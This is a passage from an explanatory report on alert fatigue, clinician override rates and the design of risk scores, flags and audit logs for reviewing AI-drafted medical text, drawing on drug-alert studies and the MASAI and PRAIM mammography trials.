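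Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. The acceptance rate was 30% lower, in relative terms, for each additional reminder per visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning that the clinician had already seen the same one for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference. Acceptance of drug alerts was below 1%, which left little room for it to fall further.

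These comparisons are between clinicians, so they do not prove that adding a reminder to a visit lowers acceptance. Clinicians with more reminders may have had sicker patients, for whom the advice was less often suitable. A repeated reminder can also be useful. But the first response to a reminder strongly predicted later ones. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder once had an 88% chance of overriding it when it came back, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it.

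Ancker and colleagues found little sign that acceptance of new reminders fell over time. Of the six reminders they could follow for long enough, only one showed acceptance peaking early and then falling. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and the researchers cite another study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

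Interviews suggest that clinicians get used to alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) spoke to 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some no longer noticed certain alerts, and one described them as "part of the furniture". Others recognised an alert by its layout and dismissed it without reading the details. One said that new colours and fonts would also stop working once an alert had popped up 20 times in a day.

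Some of the doctors found it tiring to work out what an unclear alert meant and what to do about it. A doctor who checks all 116 flags could therefore be more fatigued than one who dismisses them, but only the one who dismisses them would look fatigued in the software's records.

### Ranking alerts by severity

One remedy is to make serious alerts look different from minor ones. The best-known evidence is a comparison of two hospitals by Paterno and colleagues. According to *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, clinicians accepted all of the most severe interaction alerts at the hospital that ranked them and 34% at the hospital that didn't. However, the software at the first hospital blocked clinicians from going ahead with the most dangerous combinations. The 100% acceptance rate therefore shows that blocking works, but it doesn't show that clinicians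 pay more attention to ranked alerts.

Simply labelling alerts by severity may even backfire. When van der Sijs added the level of seriousness to alert texts at a Dutch hospital, physicians were better informed but overrode more alerts. Physicians can use the labels to identify serious alerts, but also to decide which ones to skip. That may be a sensible use of their time if the ranking is good.

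Another approach is to remove the less serious alerts. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compared five months before and after a Baltimore hospital did this. The share of drug orders that set off an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the acceptance rate rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

That rise does not show that clinicians had become more attentive. Among orders with a single alert, clinicians accepted 398 of 19,217 interaction alerts before the change (2.1%) and 175 of 4,461 afterwards (3.9%). If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would have produced almost exactly these figures with no change in behaviour. The study couldn't separate severe from intermediate alerts before the change. Clinicians also paid no more attention to other alerts, since acceptance stayed at 7.7%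 for duplicate-drug alerts and fell from 21.4% to 17.9% for allergy alerts.

Even so, the hospital spared its clinicians thousands of interruptions. But it is hard to decide which alerts can safely be turned off. Van der Sijs asked hospital pharmacists and physicians from three specialties whether 24 interaction alerts that their colleagues often overrode could be switched off across the hospital. They did not unanimously agree on any of them. An alert that was obvious to a cardiologist could still be useful to a surgeon.

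### The Epic sepsis score

Whole-patient scores can also produce many false alarms. Epic, which supplies record software to many US hospitals, offers a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan.

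Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, or about 7%. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the score identified 33% of the stays with sepsis and missed the other 1,709. It also exceeded the threshold in 17% of the stays without sepsis. In total, it would have set off alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), and only 12% of those involved sepsis. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed even more cases, because the model did not separate stays with sepsis from those without it well (its AUROC was 0.63).

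The study measured the alerts the score would produce, not how clinicians reacted to them. Studies of wearable monitors provide evidence of how staff react to alerts about a patient's general condition. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts. Staff ignored some alarms and, in some hospitals, deliberately disabled them.

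Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the original version did about as well as chance when they counted only the scores from before clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis. Some of its correct alerts would therefore have given doctors information they already had. Van der Sijs and colleagues similarly distinguish an appropriate alert, which is correct for the patient, from a useful one.

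A weak score can still help in the right setting. In a randomised trial in one US emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) showed clinicians a warning based on Epic's model and notified a pharmacist. Patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under usual care. The pharmacist may have contributed as much as the score.

### When overriding is the right decision

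An override is not necessarily an error, so a high override rate doesn't show whether reviewers are judging flags well. In the example with 116 flags, a perfect reviewer would dismiss the 98 false ones, an override rate of 84.5%. A reviewer who dismissed flags at random could have the same override rate but would act on only about three of the 18 real errors.

In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven required action before the patient's next regular visit. The rest were irrelevant or were about problems the physician was already dealing with. Prescribers who responded perfectly would have overridden about 91% of those alerts.

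In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked at what physicians planned to do when they overrode an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The alert appeared 1,243 times. Physicians overrode it 59.6% of the time and asked for a reminder at the next visit another 14.6% of the time.

| Reason for overriding | Share of all alerts |
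|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 22.7% |
| Will review the chart | 15.1% |
| Will discuss with the patient | 14.4% |
| Other | 6.5% |
| Will order a different dose | 0.9% |

So in almost nine out of ten overrides, the physician chose a reason that described a next step. Many of these steps make sense, since one high reading is a poor basis for prescribing a drug. The alert also appeared as soon as the physician opened the chart, before they could talk to the patient.

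A physician who stated a plan may not have carried it out. The software required a reason for every override, and four of the five options on its list were plans. At the Alabama hospital, physicians told Masud and colleagues that they sometimes picked a meaningless reason just to get past an alert.

The better evidence that physicians took the kidney alert seriously comes from its randomised trial. Patients' blood pressure fell more when their physicians saw the alert than when they did not. Physicians who saw it placed orders in line with its advice for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% in the other group. They often did so without using the alert's own order button, so counting only clicks on that button would have missed much of the effect.

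Accepting an alert can also be a mistake. The kidney alert came with a drug order already ticked, and in four cases a physician appears to have prescribed the drug by accident. A hospital that rewarded physicians for a low override rate could easily cause more errors like these.

Other studies support the general point that alerts can improve care even if clinicians dismiss most of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that alerts improved prescribing in eight of 13 randomised trials, although most did not report whether patients benefited.

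High override rates can still cause harm. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, researchers reviewed 496 overridden interaction alerts in primary care and judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so it may overstate how often clinicians in general override alerts inappropriately. In an older study that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, experts agreed with 95.6% of the decisions to override a valid alert.

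Harm is much rarer than a bad override. In three studies in the same review, adverse events followed 2.3% to 6% of overridden alerts. Two of those studies also looked for preventable harm. One found it after 0.8% of overrides, and the other found none.

To find out whether its flags work, a hospital would need to check a sample of the dismissed ones against the chart and count how many marked real errors, which the override rate does not measure.

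### Pop-ups and highlighted text

The arithmetic of precision applies to AI text as well as to drug alerts, but much of the evidence on behaviour comes from pop-ups that interrupt clinicians during another task and require a response. One physician in the kidney study typed a plea in capital letters to get rid of an alert that "STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT". A highlight on "5 mg" interrupts less, because the physician is already reading the summary and doesn't have to click anything to continue. Override rates for drug alerts are therefore a poor guide to how often physicians would ignore highlights.

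The reviewer may also be more open to a flag than to a drug alert, because software wrote the flagged sentence and she has less reason to defend it. A drug alert usually concerns a decision that the prescriber has just made, often for a good reason.

Bedside monitor alarms are even less comparable to reviewing AI outputs than software alerts are. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, argue that monitor alarms and software alerts should be studied separately because the two have different causes and call for different responses. The laboratory experiments on alarms also mostly involved people who had to interrupt another task.

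Highlights are easier to tolerate than pop-ups, but they are also easier to miss and can still cause fatigue. The doctors in Newton and colleagues' interviews said they overlooked passive alerts, such as icons, more often than pop-ups. Some of the professional translators found highlights distracting because many marked correct words.

An interruption may be justified when the alert is specific and the remedy is clear. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, the share of sinusitis patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30% after clinics introduced a pop-up. Clinicians took a median of seven seconds to respond to it. The study compared two periods instead of randomising patients, but the increase is large. A hospital might reserve pop-ups for flagged doses that contradict the latest chart entry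 and use highlights for everything else.

The findings on repeated alerts probably carry over best. A patient who stays for two weeks may have a new AI draft every morning, and a detector that flags her correct apixaban dose on Monday will probably flag it again on Tuesday. Masud and colleagues estimate that software could suppress 52% to 70% of allergy alerts by taking account of drugs the patient had already received, though they don't yet know how many could be suppressed safely. Software for discharge summaries could hide a flag once the physician dismissed it, and show it again if either the draft or the chart entry changed. But if the physician had dismissed the flag without checking it, the software could hide a real error.

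## Using a score to choose cases and flags to guide the reading

Flags are right more often where errors are more common, so a hospital can have physicians open only the summaries with higher risk scores and show them flags inside those. Breast screening programmes have tried versions of this arrangement on hundreds of thousands of women, but there is still little evidence for text.

### Two hours for a hundred drafts

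The arrangement has four steps:

1. The software gives every draft a risk score before anyone opens it.
2. The hospital chooses two cut-offs, based on how much time its physicians have and how much harm a missed error would do.
3. Drafts above the upper cut-off get a full review, in which a physician checks every claim and searches the chart for omissions. Drafts between the cut-offs get a light review of the flagged claims only. The rest go out unread.
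4. The software shows its flags in the drafts that a physician opens, either immediately or after a first reading.

Suppose 100 discharge summaries contain 20 wrong claims and 10 serious omissions, and one physician has two hours to review them. A full review takes her five minutes per summary, and a light review takes a minute and a half.

| Score | Drafts | Wrong claims | Omissions | Review | Time |
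|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15 | 10 | 4 | Full | 75 min |
| Middle | 30 | 7 | 3 | Light | 45 min |
| Low | 55 | 3 | 3 | None | 0 min |

If the flags mark 90% of the wrong claims and she recognises every fault she checks, she finds about 20 of the 30 faults. She could also have spent the two hours differently.

| Use of the two hours | Wrong claims found (of 20) | Omissions found (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
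| Full review of 24 drafts picked at random | 5 | 2 |
| Full review of the 24 highest-scoring drafts | 12 | 5 |
| Light review of the 80 highest-scoring drafts | 17 | 0 |
| Full review of 15 drafts and light review of 30 | 16 | 4 |

The mixture finds the most faults in total, but only because the total includes omissions. A hospital that cared only about wrong claims would do slightly better with 80 light reviews.

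The cut-offs in this example come from the physician's available time. The cost of a miss gives a different cut-off, because a full review is worth doing whenever

expected faults corrected × cost of missing one > cost of the review.

If the hospital would spend 100 minutes of a physician's time to stop one fault from reaching the next doctor, a five-minute review is worth doing for any draft with more than 0.05 expected faults. The low-scoring drafts average 0.11 (6 faults in 55 drafts), so by this standard the hospital should review most of them too, which would take up to 275 more minutes. When the cut-off set by reviewers' available time is this far above the one set by the value of a review, the hospital has too few reviewers, and choosing drafts better can only partly make up for the shortage.

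The flags are also more reliable in the drafts she reads in full. If the software flags 10% of correct claims, about 39% of the flags in the high-scoring group mark real errors, compared with 15.5% across all hundred drafts. This improvement depends on the score and the flags coming from separate methods. A score that combines the claim probabilities also rises when the detector wrongly rates correct claims as likely errors, so it would also send her the drafts with the most false flags.

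### Choosing cases by more than their risk

The riskiest case isn't always the best use of a reviewer's time. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking AI answers by

review value = risk × ease of repair × severity / cost of review.

They tested this on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims. Half of the answers were deliberately wrong, and only 144 could be reviewed. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value both filled the queue almost entirely with wrong answers, but the available evidence could correct about 43 errors in the risk queue and about 102 in the review-value queue.

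No people reviewed the answers in this test. Fixed rules determined which errors counted as repairable, and the ranking favoured similar kinds of error. It also left more of the severe errors unreviewed. In one run, none of the 60 answers that distorted the scope of a claim was selected for review. A hospital that ranked drafts this way might correct many wrong telephone numbers but send out misleading accounts of an illness without review.

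*Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) recommends assigning spare peer reviewers to academic papers near the acceptance line, where another opinion is most likely to change the decision. By the same reasoning, a draft that is almost certainly bad needs rewriting more than careful review.

*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that gives AI-written medical texts one of four grades: no review needed, review optional, review required, or rewrite required. The checker also assesses specific errors, such as invented or missing claims. The researchers trained ten language models and compared their grades with physicians' grades on 840 texts. The average F1 was 0.83 for separating safe texts from unsafe ones, but only 0.51 for choosing among the four grades. Software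 like this may therefore be good enough to decide whether a physician should look at a draft, but much less reliable at deciding how closely. The study did not test whether physicians who followed the grades would catch more errors.

### The Swedish MASAI trial

Google DeepMind tested routing by confidence with online workers who judged single sentences. The MASAI trial tested a score and flags together, with radiologists doing their normal work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

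*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, in which software gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of exams expected at each level. One radiologist read the exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In exams that scored 8 or above, the software also marked suspicious areas and scored each one. Radiologists could see the exam's score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only at the end of their reading.

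The main results on missed cancers come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms (women recalled without cancer) | 772 | 765 |
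| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings with AI support, but the trial did not measure the time saved. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report on the first 80,000 women, estimated that AI support would have saved one radiologist reading 50 exams an hour 4.6 months.

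Cancers found between screenings matter because the first reading may have missed them. They were 12% less common with AI support, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The trial met its main aim of showing that AI support did not raise their number by 20% or more.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Based on the rates in the table, screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while about 11 fewer were diagnosed between screenings (82 with AI and 93 without). Some of those 76 might not have caused symptoms for years, if ever. Twenty-three of the 76 were in situ cancers, which had not spread into surrounding tissue.

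### What the trial can't separate

The AI group differed from the standard group in several ways. Its radiologists had fewer exams to read twice, saw a risk score for nearly every exam, and could turn on marks for the more suspicious ones. They were also told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. No group had only the score or only the marks.

The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the scores, hoping to make them quicker to suspect cancer in high-scoring exams and slower to suspect it in low-scoring ones. In signal detection terms, they wanted the score to shift the radiologist's criterion in the right direction for each exam.

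The routing probably explains the smaller workload but not the extra cancers found. Exams with a score of 10 had two readers, as in the standard group, and the others had one reader instead of two. Radiologists are unlikely to find 29% more cancers with fewer readings, unless having less to read made them much more careful. The gain more likely came from the marks, the visible scores or the recall instruction, but the trial can't show how much each contributed. Measuring this would require more groups, such as one with the same routing but hidden scores and no marks.

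The scores separated the exams well. Among about the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 208 of the 244 cancers found at screening were in the 2,875 exams that scored 10. Radiologists still used their own judgment. By the end of the trial, the software had put 655 exams in the top 1% category, and radiologists had recalled only 39% of those women.

### The German PRAIM study and its second-look alert

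In Germany's PRAIM study, two radiologists still read every exam. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed 461,818 exams from 12 screening sites. Vara's software tagged 56.7% of the exams as normal in the radiologists' worklist.

It also had a second-look alert for roughly the most suspicious 1.5% of exams. A radiologist first read the exam without any marks. The alert appeared only if she called the exam normal, showing her the suspicious area and prompting her to reconsider. These are the results for the 260,739 women whose exams at least one radiologist read with the software.

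| Stage | Exams |
|---|---|
| Software rated the exam suspicious enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had called it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman returned for more tests | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

Radiologists saw alerts on only 0.9% of exams, whereas marks were available for about 30% of exams in MASAI. About one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis. The strict threshold partly explains why there were so few alerts. Waiting until after the first reading to show alerts removed another 1,726 (44%), most of them for exams that radiologists already considered suspicious. The delay also avoids the attention capture that early marks can cause.

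After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. Radiologists recalled slightly fewer women with the software, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 204 cancers found after alerts equal 0.8 per 1,000 women, so the alert could account for most of the increase, although the second radiologist might have caught some of those cancers without it.

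Alerts on disagreement need a strict threshold to work well. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, used a looser one. Two radiologists read each exam without seeing the AI's result, and any exam with the software's top score, about 8% of the total, also went to a meeting where radiologists could see the AI's result. This added 861 exams to the meetings and led to 10 extra cancer detections, one for every 86 added exams. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a similar check on a whole team's decision, in which senior radiologists reviewed an exam again only if the AI would have recalled the woman and the team would not.

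The same calculation for text is discouraging unless the detector is strict. In the earlier example, 18 of the 116 flags marked real errors. Suppose the physician corrects 60% of those errors before she sees any flags, and the software then shows only the flags on claims she left unchanged. She would see about 105 flags, of which about 7 would be correct. Most of the hidden flags would be correct ones, because she has no reason to change claims that were flagged falsely. With the strictest threshold in that example, she would see about 15 flags, and a third of them would be correct.

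### Radiologists who switched software

Radiologists in PRAIM chose whether to use the AI software for each exam, so exams were not assigned to groups at random. They could also see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some used the AI software to read the exams tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which had better zoom controls and made it easier to share notes with colleagues when they met to discuss suspicious exams.

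Eisemann and colleagues call this reading behaviour bias. It gave the AI group a larger share of easy exams. In that group, 59.4% of exams had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the group without AI. A simple comparison would therefore have understated how many extra cancers radiologists found with the software. The researchers changed their analysis plan to correct for the tag and for which radiologists had read each exam.

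The correction changed the AI group's recall rate from higher than the comparison group's (44.5 per 1,000 women against 38.4) to slightly lower (37.4 against 38.3). Several further checks supported the corrected results, but the finding on recalls depends heavily on the correction. MASAI's random assignment avoided this problem.

The switching also shows how one part of a combined design can undermine another. In the group without AI, the software rated 3,140 exams suspicious enough for an alert, but radiologists could not see those alerts. Some of the exams were in that group because radiologists had noticed the missing "normal" tag and switched software. A hospital could avoid this by building the scores and flags into the program that physicians already use for every draft.

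### Confident mistakes that nobody reads

A case with a wrongly low score may never reach a person. In Lehnen and colleagues' study, 13 of the 115 cancers scored below 10. Four of them were triple-negative, an aggressive type, with scores of 9, 7, 6 and 2. Radiologists found all 13 because two people read every exam.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams tagged normal. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer exams to read and recalled 15% fewer women than the group without AI, while finding 16.7% more cancers. They would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among 154,891 exams tagged normal in the AI group. The calculation leaves out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, since these would only be found later.

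Human readers would also miss some of the confident mistakes. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports that 26 of 1,254 breast cancers had the lowest AI score. Radiologists had found only three of those at screening, and the other 23 were diagnosed between screenings.

Confident mistakes in discharge summaries could be more concentrated. A detector that treats the usual apixaban dose as safe will give a low score to every draft that wrongly lists it, so the same error could go out unread in many summaries. The hospital could look for such patterns by having a physician review a random sample of low-scoring drafts. If she found no errors in 300 drafts, the hospital could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of low-scoring drafts contained an error she would recognise. At five minutes per draft, the review would take 25 hours.

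### Reading low-scoring cases less closely

Even reviewers who read the low-scoring cases may learn to expect nothing in them. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for exams tagged normal, 30 seconds for exams with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds for those the software rated most suspicious. Some of this difference is reasonable, since normal exams are easier to read, and the study can't show how much came from reviewers reading less carefully.

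The MASAI figures show why staying alert would be difficult. In the first report, screening found six cancers among the 30,464 exams that scored 1 to 7. A radiologist reading only those exams, at 50 an hour, would see a cancer about once every 100 hours. If she read only exams that scored 10, she would see three or four an hour. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and here the reader would also know from the score that they are rare.

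Lång and colleagues found no sign that this did harm in their trial, but they warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on AI over time, especially if studies show that it is safe. A physician who skims a draft because of its low score is unlikely to notice if the score is wrong. Hiding the score would help only partly if high-scoring drafts arrived in a separate list, because she could still tell roughly how a draft scored from the list it was in.

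### Thresholds that drift

A cut-off that works at one hospital or in one year may be wrong for another. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography software at two NHS screening services in London without letting it affect any woman's care. They set the first cut-offs using older mammograms and checked the results after about two weeks.

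| Share of women recalled | Service 1: AI | Service 1: first radiologist | Service 2: AI | Service 2: first radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The researchers wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first radiologist's. The adjustment achieved this at the first service but not at the second.

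The software still ranked the exams well, with an AUROC of 0.98 for cancers found at screening, the same as on the older mammograms. But the scores had shifted, so the old cut-off now selected too many women. The first thresholds came from data about eight years old, and the equipment and the radiologists' habits had changed since. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer scanner model, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model by the same manufacturer.

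Software updates can also change what a score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the program used in MASAI. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Both versions gave their top score to about 45% of the cancers found between screenings. A hospital that updates its software would therefore need to check its cut-offs again.

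A hospital could avoid sudden changes in workload by always reviewing the same share of drafts, such as the riskiest 15%. But if a new language model began to make more errors, physicians would still review the same number of drafts, and the extra errors would go out in the unread ones. With a fixed cut-off, the number of drafts for review would probably rise, so the hospital would at least see that something had changed.

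The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025, in *ESR Essentials*) state that the best way to use AI in screening is still unknown, and that any programme adopting it should monitor recalls, biopsies and cancers found. Recall rates are available within weeks, so Kelly and colleagues used them to adjust the thresholds. Recall rates make it much easier to spot a threshold that selects too many cases than one that selects too few, because a fall in recalls can look like an improvement until the missed cancers appear.

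## What each design leaves for an auditor

Suppose the discharge summary goes out with the wrong dose. A week later, the family doctor notices that the patient is taking twice as much apixaban as the hospital intended, and the hospital asks an auditor to find out how the mistake got through. What the auditor can learn depends largely on what the checking software stored when the physician reviewed the draft.

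### One wrong dose in two logs

The software could have left either of these entries, depending on its design.

| | Flag log | Score log |
|---|---|---|
| Item checked | "apixaban 5 mg twice a day" | The whole summary |
| Detector's result | 40% likely to be wrong | 40% risk of error |
| Threshold | Highlight above 30% | Full review above 30% |
| Evidence | Order for 2.5 mg, with its date | Not stored |
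| Detector version | 3.2 | Not stored |
| Physician's action | Dismissed the flag at 8:14:09, four seconds after it appeared | Signed the summary unchanged at 8:16 |
| Reason given | "Matches the chart" | Not stored |

The flag log shows that the detector flagged the wrong dose, which is the first thing the auditor will want to know. The score log can't show whether the wrong dose raised the score, because a 40% risk for the whole summary could have come from any of its claims.

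It is harder to tell whether the physician saw the flag. She dismissed the highlight after four seconds, so she probably noticed it, but she may not have read the chart entry. The score log shows only that she signed the summary.

The auditor can check her reason for dismissing the flag against the chart. If the chart also contains an old entry for 5 mg, she may have looked at that one by mistake. If it doesn't, she probably clicked without looking. A physician who sees only a score has no flag to dismiss, so the score log contains no such reason.

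An auditor cannot tell from one case in either log whether the threshold was sound. The detector's result here was above the threshold in both designs, so a lower threshold would not have helped. To judge the threshold, the auditor needs many cases, including some below it that a person has checked.

If the detector failed to flag the dose, it needs improvement, but if the physician dismissed a correct flag, the physician may need a better display or more time. In the score log, an auditor couldn't distinguish these failures, because both would appear as a signed summary with a number next to it.

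A flag log that contains only flags is much less useful, because the auditor can't tell whether the detector cleared an unmarked dose or never checked it. The log should also list the claims that passed and the sentences the software dropped. An omission, such as leaving out the patient's fall, would not appear in either log unless the software looked for omissions.

### Where scores are easier to audit

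Scores work well for testing the software across thousands of drafts. To test calibration, an auditor can have clinicians check 400 drafts that scored about 40%, which is enough to estimate the drafts' real error rate to within about five percentage points. An auditor can't run this test on a log of highlights without probabilities.

If the flag log stores probabilities, the auditor can test how well calibrated they are for individual claims. But claims in the same draft are often wrong together. An update to the tool that splits drafts into claims can also turn one claim into four, which makes claim-level figures from before and after the update hard to compare, whereas figures for whole drafts aren't affected.

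Scores also make it easy to compare groups of patients. Suppose drafts that score 40% contain errors 40% of the time for patients who speak English and 50% of the time for patients who need an interpreter. The score understates the risk for the second group, so their drafts get less review than they should. By the sample-size formula given earlier, the auditor would need about 380 checked drafts from each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

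Flag logs are also far larger than score logs. The best versions of the VeriFact checker retrieved 50 facts from the patient's record for every claim. At that rate, a hospital that checked 100 ten-claim summaries a day would store about 18 million retrieved facts a year, compared with 36,500 scores if it stored one per summary. It could save space by storing links to the record instead, as long as each link leads to the version of the entry that the checker used.

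With either design, most of the effort in an audit goes into having clinicians establish what was wrong. Chung and colleagues report that clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements, with three people judging each one, or almost two and a half minutes per judgment. At that rate, one clinician would need about 150 hours to check 380 summaries of ten claims each.

### The record behind a VeriFact verdict

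The VeriFact checker already produces much of what a flag log should contain, because it gives evidence and a reason with each verdict. An auditor can use these to see whether the checker retrieved the wrong evidence or misinterpreted relevant evidence.

The hospital has to save this material when the checker runs, because a second run may give a different verdict. Chung and colleagues found that some verdicts changed as they increased the number of retrieved facts from 5 to 50, usually towards the clinicians' verdict. The software also retries with more randomness when the language model produces an unusable answer. The log should therefore include the checker's settings as well as its version.

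A complete record can still support a wrong conclusion if the checker relied on an outdated chart entry. Clinicians sometimes copy old information into new notes, so a recently dated entry may still be outdated.

The checker also often chose "not supported" where clinicians chose "not addressed". On summaries written by people, merging these two negative verdicts raised its agreement with clinicians by 10–15%. Auditors should therefore treat a "not supported" verdict as weak evidence that the chart contradicts a claim.

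The physician's edits complicate the record further. She may add something the patient told her that isn't in the chart, and the checker is less accurate on such additions. Chung and colleagues expect its agreement with clinicians on individual claims to fall from 88.8% towards 79.2% as people add such information. The hospital should keep both the original draft and the signed version so that an auditor can tell which sentences the physician wrote.

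### InkSync's trace of AI-written text

*Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) describes InkSync, a text editor that keeps track of who wrote what. A language model suggests edits to a document, and the writer accepts or dismisses each one. If an edit adds information, InkSync warns that the information is unverified, and the writer can ask for suggested web searches to check it.

The warning marks what is new rather than what is wrong, because newness is easier for the model to judge. The researchers labelled 200 edits by hand and agreed with the model on 97.5% of them.

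Later, an auditor can open a view that highlights all the AI-written text still in the document, in yellow if it added information and in grey if it didn't. The auditor can run the same kind of searches and mark each passage as verified, incorrect or unclear.

Laban and colleagues tested this with 35 people who customised emails for a fictional travel agency. They instructed the model to include subtle factual mistakes in about half of its suggestions.

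| Support | Wrong suggestions that people kept out or caught |
|---|---|
| None | 23.4% |
| Warnings and help with checking | 43.5% |
| Warnings, help with checking and a later audit | 73% |

Judging by the last two rows, the auditors caught about half of the errors that writers had let through. Writers checked only about two of the six suggestions they received in a session, while the auditors were told to check all the AI-written text. A check took 44 seconds on average.

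Some of the improvement may come from practice, since participants apparently edited without the warnings first. Some may also come from the warnings making people more suspicious in general. The main results don't rule this out, because they don't include how many accurate suggestions people rejected.

An InkSync trace would show that the AI wrote the apixaban dose as "5 mg" and whether anyone had marked it as verified. The warnings would be less useful, because an AI-written discharge summary is almost all new text, so nearly every sentence would have a warning.

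### Finding faulty alerts at the Mayo Clinic

Hospitals already use logs to find malfunctioning alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined six months of records from the Mayo Clinic's hospitals, which contained about 51 million alert events. Of these, 92.7% came from alerts that didn't interrupt anyone or never appeared on a screen. A log of what software generates can therefore differ greatly from what staff see, so a flag log should record whether each flag was displayed.

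About 1,500 alerts could interrupt staff, but 11 of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The researchers ranked alerts by number of overrides, looked for sudden changes in how often each one appeared, and presented the results to a panel of more than 30 specialists.

The panel could explain why staff overrode many of the alerts. The most frequent of these, about unverified home medications, appeared 303,166 times, and staff took no action 99% of the time. It went off when physicians opened the medication list before pharmacists had finished with it. Another alert, about suicidal thoughts, responded to diagnoses such as depression on a patient's general problem list rather than to the reason for admission.

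The panel did not recognise an alert about missing isolation precautions for infected patients. The number of these alerts had risen sharply in April 2023, mostly at one location. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it. Interviews with clinical staff and managers then linked the rise to several causes, including the end of universal masking for COVID-19. The logs showed when and where the rise began, but explaining it required people who knew the hospital.

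A hospital could monitor its flags in the same way. If a new order form changed how doses appear in the chart, the detector might start flagging every blood thinner. A weekly count of flags by drug would show the jump, while an average risk score for all summaries might barely change.

### Why a click doesn't prove a check

Logs record mouse and keyboard actions, which may reveal little about what people read or thought. The blood-pressure alert that Samal and colleagues studied required physicians to give a reason for each override. Some typed comments would help a hospital fix the alert, such as "Does not have CKD" (chronic kidney disease), but another was just "x". Physicians could also avoid giving a reason by asking for a reminder at the next visit.

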